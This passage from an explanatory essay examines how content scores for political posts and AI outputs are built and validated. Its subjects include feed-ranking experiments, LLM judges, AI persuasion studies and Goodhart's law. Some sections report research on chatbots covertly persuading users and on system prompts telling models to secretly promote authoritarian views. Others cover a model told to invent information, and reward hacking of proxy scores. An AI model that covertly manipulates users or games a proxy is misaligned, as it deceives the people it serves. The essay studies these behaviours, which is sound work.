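true share = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

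In the example with rare posts, the classifier marks 5.85 percent of posts, and (.0585 − .05) / (.90 − .05) = .01, which is the true share. But here small mistakes in the error rates can greatly change the corrected share. If the false alarm rate is really 5 percent but we estimate it at 5.5 percent from a validation sample, the corrected share is about 0.4 percent, less than half the true share.

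Browser extensions remove much of the error in reported media use. Piccardi and colleagues' extension recorded every post that stayed on the screen for at least a second, although a second isn't long enough to read most posts. It didn't record what participants saw on their phones, so the researchers asked them to use X only on a computer.

### Errors that posts have in common

Averaging over posts reduces the model's scoring error only if the error varies from post to post. Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw about 350 political posts in a week. If the model's score for each post is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the error in the weekly mean has a standard deviation of 0.08 points. Suppose the model also misjudges each account's style, for example by taking one writer's sarcasm literally, and these errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between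 accounts. With ten accounts that post equally often, they add an error with a standard deviation of 0.16 points to the weekly mean. If half the posts come from one of the ten, this rises to 0.26 points. Another thousand posts from the same accounts, in the same proportions, wouldn't reduce it.

Errors connected with a topic are more serious, because topics are also connected with attitudes. Suppose a model scores every post about immigration one point too high. If 40 percent of the political posts a person sees are about immigration, their mean score will be 0.4 points too high, however many posts they see. People who see many such posts may also dislike the other party more than average, perhaps because they follow accounts that reflect their views. Higher feed scores would then be correlated with colder feelings toward the other party, even if the posts had no effect. The attenuation formula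 doesn't apply, because it assumes that the errors are unrelated to attitudes.

A single scoring error can also affect the exposure figures of many readers. To save time, Piccardi and colleagues stored each post's score and reused it whenever the post appeared in another feed, so if GPT-3.5 scored a very popular post wrongly, the error affected the figures of everyone who saw it. The model also scored up to ten posts in one request, so a furious post might have influenced the scores of the others. Researchers could check for shared errors by having people rescore the most-viewed posts and a sample from each major topic and account, as well as a random sample of all posts.

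Random assignment protects the main result of a feed experiment from these scoring errors. The treatment and control groups should see similar accounts and topics before the ranking changes, so misreading immigration posts can't by itself create a difference in warmth between the groups. It can still make the number of posts in the dose calculation wrong.

### Weak posts with many views

A post's total effect on a population depends on how many people see it as well as on what it does to each of them. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated both for links about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook, in a study published in 2024. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, they combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate how each of 13,206 links affected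 people's intention to get vaccinated. They then weighted each link's effect by its views:

effect per user = Σ (views of link j × effect of one view of link j) / number of users.

Fact-checkers had flagged some of the links as misinformation. A view of a flagged link did more harm than a view of an unflagged link that was sceptical of vaccines. But MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that flagged links received only 0.3 percent of the links' 2.7 billion views. According to CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, unflagged sceptical links lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per user and flagged links by 0.05 points, a 46-fold difference. Allen's thesis, *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale*, notes that mainstream articles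 about rare deaths after vaccination had hundreds of millions of views.

The flagged links had about 8 million views among some 233 million users, so a total effect of 0.05 points per user works out to about 1.4 points per view. Each view of an unflagged link had a smaller effect, so sceptical unflagged links must have had more than 46 times as many views, or at least 370 million.

Because the formula is a sum, it assumes that a person's fifth alarming headline affects them as much as the first. Habituation would reduce the total for common links much more than for rare ones. Suppose that only the first link of each kind affects a person and that views are distributed randomly among users. With 370 million views, or 1.6 per user, about 80 percent of users would see at least one sceptical unflagged link, and the total effect of such links would be halved. The difference would then be about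 23-fold, so the conclusion would hold, but the exact figure depends on an assumption that experiments with single links can't test. People may also pay more attention to a headline in an experiment than in a feed, though that would affect both totals.

A cut-off of four on the AAPA scale could have the same weakness as the fact-checkers' flag. If posts that score 3 have half the effect per view of posts that score 6, but get ten times as many views, their total effect is five times as large, yet none of them counts as AAPA. A sum weighted by views would include them, but to make it accurate, researchers would need to know the effect of each score, which nobody has measured.

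### Strong persuasion that rarely reaches anyone

In a chatbot experiment, exposure had the opposite effect and made a very persuasive technique almost harmless. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and had registered voters use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

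| Treatment | Effect on attitudes (standard deviations) | Effect on support for $1,500 a month (percentage points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

There were few openings to mention basic income, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen it because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. After five weeks, it had come up in conversation for only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's service, but 40 percent of the covert group still never came across the subject.

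Rarity explains only part of the result. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for those people, which is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The amount of text doesn't explain the rest. People whose chatbot argued for basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those whose chatbot argued against it had 1.8. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, so the totals were roughly 160 and 100 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If persuasion depended only on the number of words, the eight weeks of conversations should have had about half to three-quarters of the effect of the open conversation, but they had a tenth. A passing remark seems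 to persuade much less than the same number of words in a sustained argument, and adding up scores for separate messages would miss that difference.

Velez and colleagues also found no sign that more exposure had a larger effect. They used earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would offer. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the lowest third had 0.78, but the effects were similar in both groups. This is limited evidence against summing scores, because the estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the additional effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in predicted exposure runs from −0.045 to 0.038, so the additional effect could be as large as the whole average effect of 0.034.

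The covert chatbot's effect may have faded with time. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opportunity for such a conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous seven days. Weekly surveys showed no build-up in the effect over the eight weeks. In a separate test on the same service, the chatbot praised social media to people who had been paid to discuss it. This shifted their views by 0.168 standard deviations at first, and the shift was 0.101 three weeks later. If the effect faded at a constant rate, its half-life was about four weeks, compared with 8.5 days for partisan animosity. Velez and colleagues caution against interpreting the 24-hour and seven-day results as causal, because participants chose when to talk about subjects such as money and work, and those who did so just before the survey may have been easier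 to persuade.

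## What does such a score mean for text written by an AI model?

A chatbot's answer can get a content score just as a post can, and the score can be read in the same three ways: as a measure of the attitude the text expresses, the subject it depicts or its effect on the reader. Researchers who score AI outputs often want to read it in a fourth way, as evidence of a stable disposition of the model, such as a tendency to favour obedience to authority in whatever it writes. This is like inferring something about an author from a post, but it is more complicated because a chatbot writes what someone has asked for, whereas people mostly decide for themselves what to post.

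### Scores that come from the request

Suppose a coder rates four invented answers for authoritarian submission, which means accepting and complying with authority, on a scale from 1 (no sign) to 3 (strong presence).

| What the user wanted | Part of the answer | Attitude voiced | Subject depicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator's speech for a school play | "Obey, and you will be safe. Those who question me endanger you all." | 3, in the character's voice | 3 |
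| A report of what a general said on the radio | "He told listeners that a good citizen never questions orders." | 1 | 3 |
| The best case for emergency rule, for a debate | "An emergency government can act while a parliament is still arguing." | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Advice about a neighbour who jokes about the president | "Report him. Loyal citizens protect their leaders from ridicule." | 3 | 3 |

A coder who sees only the answers will give the speech and the advice the same rating. But only the advice is evidence that the model favours submission, because nobody asked the model to take that side. The other answers can still influence people. For example, the debate argument reveals nothing about the model but could have a large effect if it persuades the student who requested it.

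Some rubrics deal with part of this problem. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) has a language model rate text from 1 to 6 on the 19 Schwartz values. Under its rubric, naming a value can't raise the score, and only the recommendations, actions, trade-offs and reasoning count. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses a scale that runs from strong opposition to strong alignment, so a text that attacks a value and one that ignores it get different scores. Neither approach would lower the debate argument's rating, because the argument does recommend emergency rule.

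Judges also don't always apply the rubric they are given. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed either the answer or the criterion and found that language models often failed to change their verdict. Classifiers that saw only the rubric, not the answers, could partly predict the verdicts. Anyone who scores outputs can run the reversal test, for example by changing "report him" to "leave him alone" and seeing whether the score falls.

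### What repeated sampling would have to show

Asking a model the same question a hundred times shows only how it answers that question. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes this point about language models used as raters, where a result that holds across repeated runs generalises only to the same prompt and model. When a model is the writer, evidence of a disposition has to come from many prompts and several kinds of task.

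Zhao, Gao and colleagues turned this requirement into three tests in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026). They collected 345,667 records of AI agents carrying out tasks such as software engineering, research and customer dialogue, and analysed a sample of 27,803 from 80 models. They measured 318 features, including how often an agent planned and which kinds of words it used, and adjusted them for the task and the software around the model.

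| Test | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stability within a task | Split each model's records for a task into random halves, correlate the halves' averages (r), and compute 2r / (1 + r) | .70 |
| Consistency across tasks | Correlate the models' averages in one task with their averages in another, then average over pairs of tasks | .30 |
| Differences between models | Variance between models / (variance between models + variance within models) | .10 |

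Only 79 features passed all three, and the thresholds are fairly lenient. At a consistency of .30, a model's standing in one task accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in its standing in another. When 10 percent of the variance lies between models, a single record has a reliability of .10 as a measure of its model, and it takes 36 records to reach .80. A feature can therefore be a real disposition even though one output is very weak evidence of it.

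Rewording a prompt is a weak test of consistency. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between countries, for example by which had "better vibes", with no further context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For one Llama model, rewording the instructions significantly changed a country's rank in 8.9 percent of comparisons, while changing the writing task did so in 35.6 percent. Some preferences were much more stable. In a second experiment, on which outcomes models prefer, nuclear war stayed near the bottom in every context. The length of an answer may matter too, since *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values inferred from models' short outputs and those inferred from their long ones.

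Researchers have also tried to calculate how much of a score is due to the model itself. *EigenBench* (2025) tested five models under five personas, such as "utilitarian" and "empathetic", and attributed 79 percent of the variance in scores to the persona and 21 percent to the model. It interprets the 21 percent as a sign of dispositions that persist across prompts. But the model's share depends on the personas chosen, and more extreme ones would probably have reduced it. It also depends on the behaviour being measured. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the share of reliably measurable variance that was specific to a model ranged from about 4 percent, for measures of which subjects models found hard, to about 97 percent, for evaluations of how they act as agents.

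### Scoring outputs for authoritarianism, personality and values

Three recent studies rated model outputs with constructs defined for people. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) looked for authoritarianism, and *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) rated the Big Five personality traits. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) used Schwartz's values to label the morals that people and models drew from stories. By contrast, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used traits devised for language models.

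| Study | Rubric | Judge | Outputs | Check on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einwiller and colleagues | Authoritarian aggression, submission and conventionalism, each present or absent | A version of Gemma 4 trained for the task | 1,000 answers from each of 17 models | 296 answers labelled by people, 80% of them used for training |
| Nagao and colleagues | Five personality traits, from 1 to 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,080 dialogues in English and 1,080 in Japanese, all by GPT-5.2 | A second model's ratings of the English dialogues (r = .50 to .90); no human ratings |
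| *Lessons Without Borders?* | Ten basic values, or none | GPT-4o and Gemini | 392 morals by models, 588 by people | Comparison of the two judges |
| Contreras | Five traits, including guardedness and verbosity | Three language models | 2,500 answers from 25 models | 906 ratings of 300 answers by 151 people |

Einwiller and colleagues use a judge that marks a form of authoritarianism as present if an answer expresses it, openly or implicitly, without assessing it critically enough. They chose prompts that didn't demand a particular view, which excludes most requests to argue for a position. But one of their examples is "Write a policy statement for this: Saudi Arabia's politics", and a policy statement normally presents a position without criticising it. Some answers may therefore count as authoritarian because of their genre.

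After correcting for the judge's errors, the estimated share of a model's answers that were authoritarian ranges from about 1 to 7.7 percent. The correction is the same as the two-category formula for matrix back-calculation. About 59 labelled answers were left to test the judge, and the 95 percent interval for the highest rate is wide, from 4.8 to 14.1 percent.

At rates this low, a single answer provides almost no information about the model. Suppose half the answers came from a model with a rate of 1 percent and half from one with a rate of 7.7 percent. The difference between the models would explain less than 3 percent of the variance between answers, so one answer would have a reliability of about .03 as a measure of its model. The average of 1,000 answers would have a reliability of about .97, though only for political writing tasks like these.

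Einwiller and colleagues also gave the models a system prompt, a hidden instruction from the service's operator, that told them to secretly promote authoritarian views. The rate rose sharply in 15 of the 17 models. Users of such a service would read authoritarian answers however the model usually responds, so an audit of what users see has to include the operator's instructions.

Nagao and colleagues' results give strong reason not to read such a score as the model's own disposition, because one model wrote every dialogue. They told GPT-5.2 to act as a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer, sometimes with an assigned personality or style. Even with no personality assigned, the model seemed more conscientious in a shop than in casual chat, and an emotional style made it seem more agreeable but less stable. In one analysis, the role accounted for 42 percent of the variation in openness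 and the assigned personality for 25 percent. If each score described GPT-5.2 itself, the model would have many incompatible personalities. Nagao and colleagues interpret the scores as perceived personality expression, which fits the data better, although they didn't ask anyone what they perceived.

The labels in *Lessons Without Borders?* depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9 percent of the human morals and 2.6 percent of the models' morals. Gemini found none in 4.8 percent of the human morals and 0.1 percent of the models'. Both judges found values more often in the models' morals, so that comparison is fairly robust, but the share of human morals with no value was more than seven times as high with GPT-4o as with Gemini. The difference between people and models may only mean that the models write in general terms that fit the value labels.

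Judges can disagree this much on other constructs too. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts on several constructs. On average, only 34.4 percent of the variance in scores came from differences between the texts. Another 33.4 percent came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and 32.2 percent from models disagreeing about particular texts. If researchers only want to rank texts and use one judge for all of them, the consistent differences don't matter, and the ranking's reliability would be about 34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2), or .52. Averaging the scores of all seven judges would raise it to about .88.

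### Why figures from human samples don't carry over

A norm describes how a score compares with the scores of a population. For example, someone who scores 81 for social distrust is about one standard deviation above the average American partisan, based on Voelkel and colleagues' control group. An AI output that a judge rates 81 can't be placed in that distribution, because the model doesn't belong to the population.

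*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why human tests may not work on language models. Researchers calibrated the questions on people, and the construct may summarise regularities in human behaviour that models don't share. Both reasons also apply to ratings of a model's outputs. For example, "extraversion" summarises habits of feeling and behaviour that tend to go together in people, but a model can write an outgoing sales pitch without having the other habits.

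Reliability doesn't carry over either, because it depends on how much the scored objects differ. Nagao and colleagues' 2,160 dialogues all came from one model, so they can't show how reliably the ratings distinguish between models. Contreras estimated this with 25 models and found a reliability of only .31 to .62, depending on the trait, even though each model's score rested on a median of 37 human ratings. Reaching .80 would take roughly 90 to 330 such ratings per model. The traits were devised for language models, so a poor fit with human constructs can't fully explain the low reliability.

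The human ratings and the three judges' ratings in that study correlated at .51 on average across models. They differed most clearly on verbosity, where the judges' ratings correlated with word count at .87 and the human ratings at only .44. A judge's ratings can therefore be very consistent and still measure something simpler than what people notice.

Questionnaires that models fill in themselves are an even weaker guide. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. A tendency to choose one end of the answer scale, whatever the question, accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. Einwiller and colleagues found a correlation of .01 between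 authoritarianism in models' multiple-choice answers and its rate in their realistic outputs, although with 14 models the interval runs from −.47 to .61. Models may still have dispositions, but researchers who want to find them need to score outputs.

### Does the content of a conversation predict its effect?

Researchers haven't tested scores for authoritarianism or personality this way, but they have related other features of AI conversations to changes in attitudes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models. The researchers assigned the models a position on each issue and one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or giving facts. GPT-4o then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, and its counts correlated at .87 with those of professional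 fact-checkers.

Strategies that produced more claims also tended to persuade more. The correlation was .76, though the 95 percent interval ran from .05 to .99, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of attitude change on a 100-point scale. Across all the experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variability in persuasive effects. The attitude expressed in the text is not evidence of the models' dispositions in these experiments, because the models argued for whatever position they were given.

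*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that found an even closer relationship between the number of claims and persuasion. The experiments compared AI with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect.

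That figure describes groups of conversations, so it would be an ecological fallacy to infer from it alone that a person who hears more claims is persuaded more. Within a group, someone who is already interested may ask more questions and so receive more claims. The researchers also randomised the persuaders and their instructions, not the number of claims, so conversations with more claims may also differ in other ways that affect persuasion.

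Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to a causal test by making the AI write at human length and speed. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 points, to the level of coached debaters. But the average message also shrank from 294 words to 55, and replies took about 92 seconds instead of less than one. In a model that included both, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which makes length a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

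If the claims alone caused the fall, and each doubling of them has the same effect, a doubling adds about 2.6 points. The coaching offers a rough check. It raised the debaters' claims by 54 percent, which should have added about 1.6 points. The estimated gain was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, which is consistent with both the prediction and no gain.

The accuracy of claims seems to matter less than their number. The number of accurate claims explained 75 percent of the differences between groups, compared with 89 percent for the number of all claims. But being false doesn't seem to make a claim more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, telling one model to invent information made its claims slightly less accurate but didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

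A safety check that scores outputs for hostility or authoritarianism could therefore miss the most persuasive ones. A polite answer full of facts might score lowest on every attitude scale and still change a reader's mind more than an openly authoritarian speech would.

The feature that predicts attitude change may not predict what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the effects of AI conversations on support for a petition and on signing it were practically uncorrelated (r = .05). A strategy based on information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. The kind of information may matter. When Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI explain what a donation to Save the Children would achieve, people gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than after talking to a professional canvasser.

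These effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

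## Can a score guide a ranking algorithm without measuring the attitude it is named after?

A platform could use the AAPA score to choose posts, whatever the score measures. Similarly, the number of factual claims in AI conversations predicted persuasion fairly well, although it doesn't measure any attitude. Some researchers would accept this use of the score if the resulting feed is good for its users. Others want to know what a score measures before anyone acts on it.

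### The instrumental view

Jia and colleagues compare their score with the engagement metrics platforms already use, which stand in for user satisfaction and revenue and can mislead about what benefits users. They think it more productive to borrow a tested construct than to "re-invent the wheel", though they don't claim that their codebook is perfect and expect others to refine it. They write that their work is "not dependent on the exact operationalization", meaning the exact procedure that turns the construct into numbers. They care about the effect on users, and they advise companies to try hand-scored feeds on real users before automating anything.

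In their 2023 commentary *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, Bernstein, Christin and colleagues generalise the argument. Every ranking already favours some values, and today's rankings mostly favour the individual user's agency, enjoyment and stimulation. To add others, they recommend the method Jia and colleagues used. They concede that many theories may need adjusting for social media content. They also concede that a gap always remains between a value and its measurable stand-in, so they want platforms to monitor the effects on users and society.

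Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023) adds that platforms could improve several outcomes at once by modelling values explicitly. There is some evidence for this. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three language models reorder YouTube's recommendations, with instructions to keep them relevant, broaden the range of views and demote conspiratorial or extreme videos. For viewers whose recent history leaned right, the chance that such a video outranked another was 48 percent in YouTube's order and between 24 and 43 percent in the models' orders. The models' orders were as relevant to the viewing history as YouTube's, or slightly more so. But YouTube's ranking doesn't aim for that kind of relevance, and the study measured recommendations, not changes in anyone's attitudes.

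### The measurement view

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many harms from automated systems begin when designers treat a stand-in as if it were the thing they meant to measure. One of their examples is software that picks patients for extra medical care. The designers wanted the patients with the greatest needs and used predicted costs as a stand-in. Black patients had less access to care than white patients with similar needs, so they had cost less, and a model that predicted costs perfectly could still choose the wrong patients. Only 18 percent of the patients one model selected were Black, although racial disparities in health suggest the share should have been high.

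*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) recommends that designers instead start with a broad concept, narrow it to an explicit definition of which observable things count, build an instrument such as a codebook or classifier, and only then take measurements. People who can't judge a classifier can still dispute a definition, but only if designers write it down separately. Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often go straight from the broad concept to the instrument.

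The coders added the emotion cue to the codebook for the eight attitudes as they went along, so nobody had to defend the idea that emotional language is part of distrusting people in general. An explicit definition of a distrustful post would have exposed that idea to criticism.

Wallach and colleagues also argue that agreement with labelled data isn't enough to validate a measure, because such agreement covers only one narrow kind of validity. They say they don't recommend simply transferring instruments designed for people to AI systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges, as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are when they score posts.

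### Each view against the other's best case

The feed experiments are the best case for the instrumental view. Suppose a platform calls its number "score Q" and claims only that moving high-Q posts down the feed made participants about two degrees warmer towards the other party. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment supports that claim whatever Q measures. Jacobs and Wallach allow for this view, since they treat predictive validity as mainly about a score's usefulness rather than its meaning.

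Their objection applies once the platform goes beyond what the experiment supports, for example by announcing that it is reducing anti-democratic content, telling an author that a post supports violence, or introducing the score in another country. The experiment doesn't even show that Q will work at the next election. The posts will be different, and no one can judge whether the differences matter without knowing what Q responds to.

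The medical example is the strongest one for the measurement view, but testing outcomes could have caught that error too. The researchers who exposed it compared patients' predicted costs with their actual health, whereas comparing the predictions with later costs would have missed it. So testing effects protects people only if the test uses the right outcome, and that outcome needs a valid measure of its own. Jia and colleagues' outcome measure is easier to defend than their post scores, because the feeling thermometer asks people about their own feelings, as its designers intended.

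The measurement view is also incomplete, because ranking by even a perfectly valid score may make no difference to readers. The platform has to order its posts somehow, and requiring strong evidence only for new scores favors engagement ranking, which is no better established as a measure of what is good for people. But sorting by date needs no score, and on the mock feed it reduced animosity about as much as downranking did, so beating engagement ranking is a low standard for a new score.

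Wallach and colleagues ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are higher, but they don't demand proof of perfect validity. An optional feed could reasonably start with a rough score, while a default ranking for millions of people would need much stronger evidence that the score is valid.

The claim that the exact codebook doesn't matter holds for average effects but not for individual authors. Feeds based on the coders' ratings and on GPT-4's had almost the same average effect, even though the coders and GPT-4 disagreed about undemocratic practices. But the earlier post urging a governor to ignore a court ruling scores at most 11 out of 24 under the existing cues, while a codebook that followed the definition of undemocratic practices would give it the top rating on that attitude. Two codebooks could therefore reduce animosity equally while moving different people's posts down the feed.

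### What happens when an algorithm selects by the score

A score that works on ordinary posts can stop working once an algorithm selects posts by it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms from Manheim and Garrabrant: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

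The invented example below has 1,000 political posts. A post's harm is how much reading it once lowers a reader's warmth towards the other party, measured in hundredths of a degree.

| Kind of post | Number | Harm | Score at first | Score after half the hostile authors adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulting | 150 | 4 | 4 | 4 for 75 posts, 1 for 75 |
| Very insulting | 40 | 6 | 6 | 6 for 20 posts, 1 for 20 |
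| Furious protest that the model misreads | 10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The same score can be useless or very useful, depending on how strictly the algorithm selects posts. Score and harm correlate at .91 across all the posts, but at −1 among the 50 highest-scoring ones. If the algorithm moves only the ten highest-scoring posts, it moves the ten protests and prevents no harm. If it moves every post that scores 4 or more, it catches all the harmful posts along with the ten protests.

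Now suppose half the hostile authors notice that their posts reach fewer people. They drop the insults but express the same contempt politely, and their posts do as much harm as before. The correlation falls to .69, and a cut-off of 4 catches only half the harm. The average score drops by 35 percent, so a platform that monitored only the score would wrongly report progress.

The ten protests illustrate the extremal problem, in which selection reaches unusual posts where the ordinary relationship no longer holds. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the general case, with

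score = goal + error.

If the errors follow a bell curve, selecting by the score does little harm. A very high score will partly reflect luck (the regressional problem), but choosing higher scores still tends to favour the goal. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the correlation between score and goal can turn negative among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also concludes that the result depends on these extremes, so optimising an imperfect score isn't always harmful. The AAPA score can't exceed 8, which rules out enormous overestimates, but the example requires only a small group of misread posts at the top of the scale.

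Post authors' response combines the other two mechanisms, adversarial and causal. The adversarial mechanism is deliberate gaming of the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains the causal one with answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but selecting for length then produces longer answers that aren't better. Similarly, contempt may cause both the insults and the harm, so removing the insults lowers the score and leaves the harm. This example is exaggerated, since Suhay and colleagues' experiments suggest that insults themselves do some harm.

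Authors respond to rankings. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) cites research on YouTube creators who change their work to suit an algorithm they don't understand. *CHASE* (2026) simulates this for 20 rounds in six subject areas, with creators rewriting documents to rank higher with a language model. Although the ranking model never changed, the features it rewarded became less closely related to the documents' quality as assessed by other judges. The effects varied widely by subject, and real authors may adapt more slowly or care less about their rank.

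In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the software did not move photos and videos without captions, because it had no text to score. On a platform that ranked this way, someone could easily evade scoring by putting an insult in a picture without a caption.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a score as a proxy if it correlates with the true goal under ordinary behaviour, and defines optimising it as reward hacking if the true outcome ends up worse than under that behaviour. For a feed, ordinary behaviour is the existing ranking. By this definition, the feed experiments did not produce reward hacking, since people with downranked feeds were warmer towards the other party than people with unchanged feeds. But the experiments changed what a few hundred or a few thousand readers saw, so people writing posts had no reason to adapt. The experiments can't show what would happen if a whole platform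 adopted the score.

### Angry posts about injustice

Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that a score designed to detect hostility may pick up anger and protest. Anger can be an appropriate response to injustice, and protest is a necessary part of politics.

Under their codebook, a post that mentions no party could easily score as high as one that attacks a party. Take this invented post: "The state KNEW our water was poisoned and lied to us for two years. Never trust them again. March with us on Saturday!" The emotion alone earns it a 2 each for partisan animosity, undemocratic practices and violence. It also contains language that reduces trust and describes an event that harmed a community, so it gets a 3 each for opposition to cooperation, social distrust and social distance. With a 1 for undemocratic candidates and a 2 or 3 for biased evaluation of facts, the total is 18 or 19. The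 earlier post that called the other party "a pack of lying crooks" got 18. Piccardi and colleagues' later prompts drop the emotion cue, so this mistake should be less common with them.

A classifier can make many mistakes of this kind even when it finds most of the relevant posts. Ghasemian and colleagues used a prompt to label conspiratorial or extreme videos. It found 88 percent of those that human annotators had identified, but only 62 percent of the videos it flagged deserved the label. If a platform demoted every flagged video, 38 of every 100 demotions would be errors. The errors may also affect some communities more than others, because, as Jia and colleagues warn, a model might misunderstand how a particular community writes.

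A survey of readers won't reveal this drawback. People who see fewer protests about poisoned water may well feel calmer and warmer towards the other party, which would look like a success in an experiment that measures only warmth. Researchers would also have to check what share of legitimate protest posts the algorithm moves down and whether readers still hear about the issue.

For some of these posts, the high score is correct. If one party runs the state, such a post may make its readers colder towards that party, as the score predicts. Better accuracy can't settle whether to hide the post, because that is a question of values. Bernstein and colleagues ask when a platform should downrank speech that increases animosity and when it should amplify it. Jia and colleagues suggest balancing several values, for example by adding a score for civic participation that would move the post back up.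 But the second score would need its own evidence, and someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each score.

### Building a better score

The first remedy is to define a construct for posts and name it as a property of posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues do this by describing their model as labeling "value expressions" in posts. Two or three properties of text could replace the eight attitudes. One might be *hostility to a party*, defined as insulting its supporters or politicians or attributing bad motives to them as a group. Another might be *endorsement of undemocratic acts*, on a scale from condemning them through not mentioning them to recommending them, regardless of tone. The court post would score high on the second and low on the first, and the post about poisoned water would score low on both.

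People who haven't seen the coding rules should then judge a sample of posts from the definitions alone. Wallach and colleagues also recommend checking that a measure of demeaning text doesn't just detect hostile or negative text. For the eight attitudes, researchers could collect furious posts that have nothing to do with political parties and polite posts that reject an election result, then check that the scores distinguish them.

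Another remedy is to train the score on measured changes in readers. Researchers would show posts to randomly chosen people, survey them, and fit a model that predicts the change from the text. An accurate name for this score would be *predicted effect on animosity*, since it wouldn't measure what the post expresses. The measured changes would be noisy. Even if accounting for readers' earlier answers reduces the unexplained spread to 12 points, 50 readers per post leave a standard error of 1.7 points, while one post probably changes warmth by less than a tenth of a point. The model would therefore have to learn from patterns shared by hundreds of posts. It could also learn shortcuts, such as treating every mention of immigration as harmful, so researchers should test it on later posts and on topics it wasn't trained on.

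Designers need to validate whichever score they choose on whole feeds, because a feed's effect may differ from the sum of its posts' effects. They should also compare it with simpler scores. Toxicity is the obvious candidate because classifiers for it already exist, but *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) points out that toxicity is an unobservable construct too. Saha and Chandrasekharan cite research that separated incivility into vulgarity, name-calling, aspersion and stereotypes and found that they relate differently to whether people keep participating. A single toxicity score hides those differences. It can still serve as a benchmark, since a complicated score that predicts no better than a simple one doesn't justify its extra assumptions.

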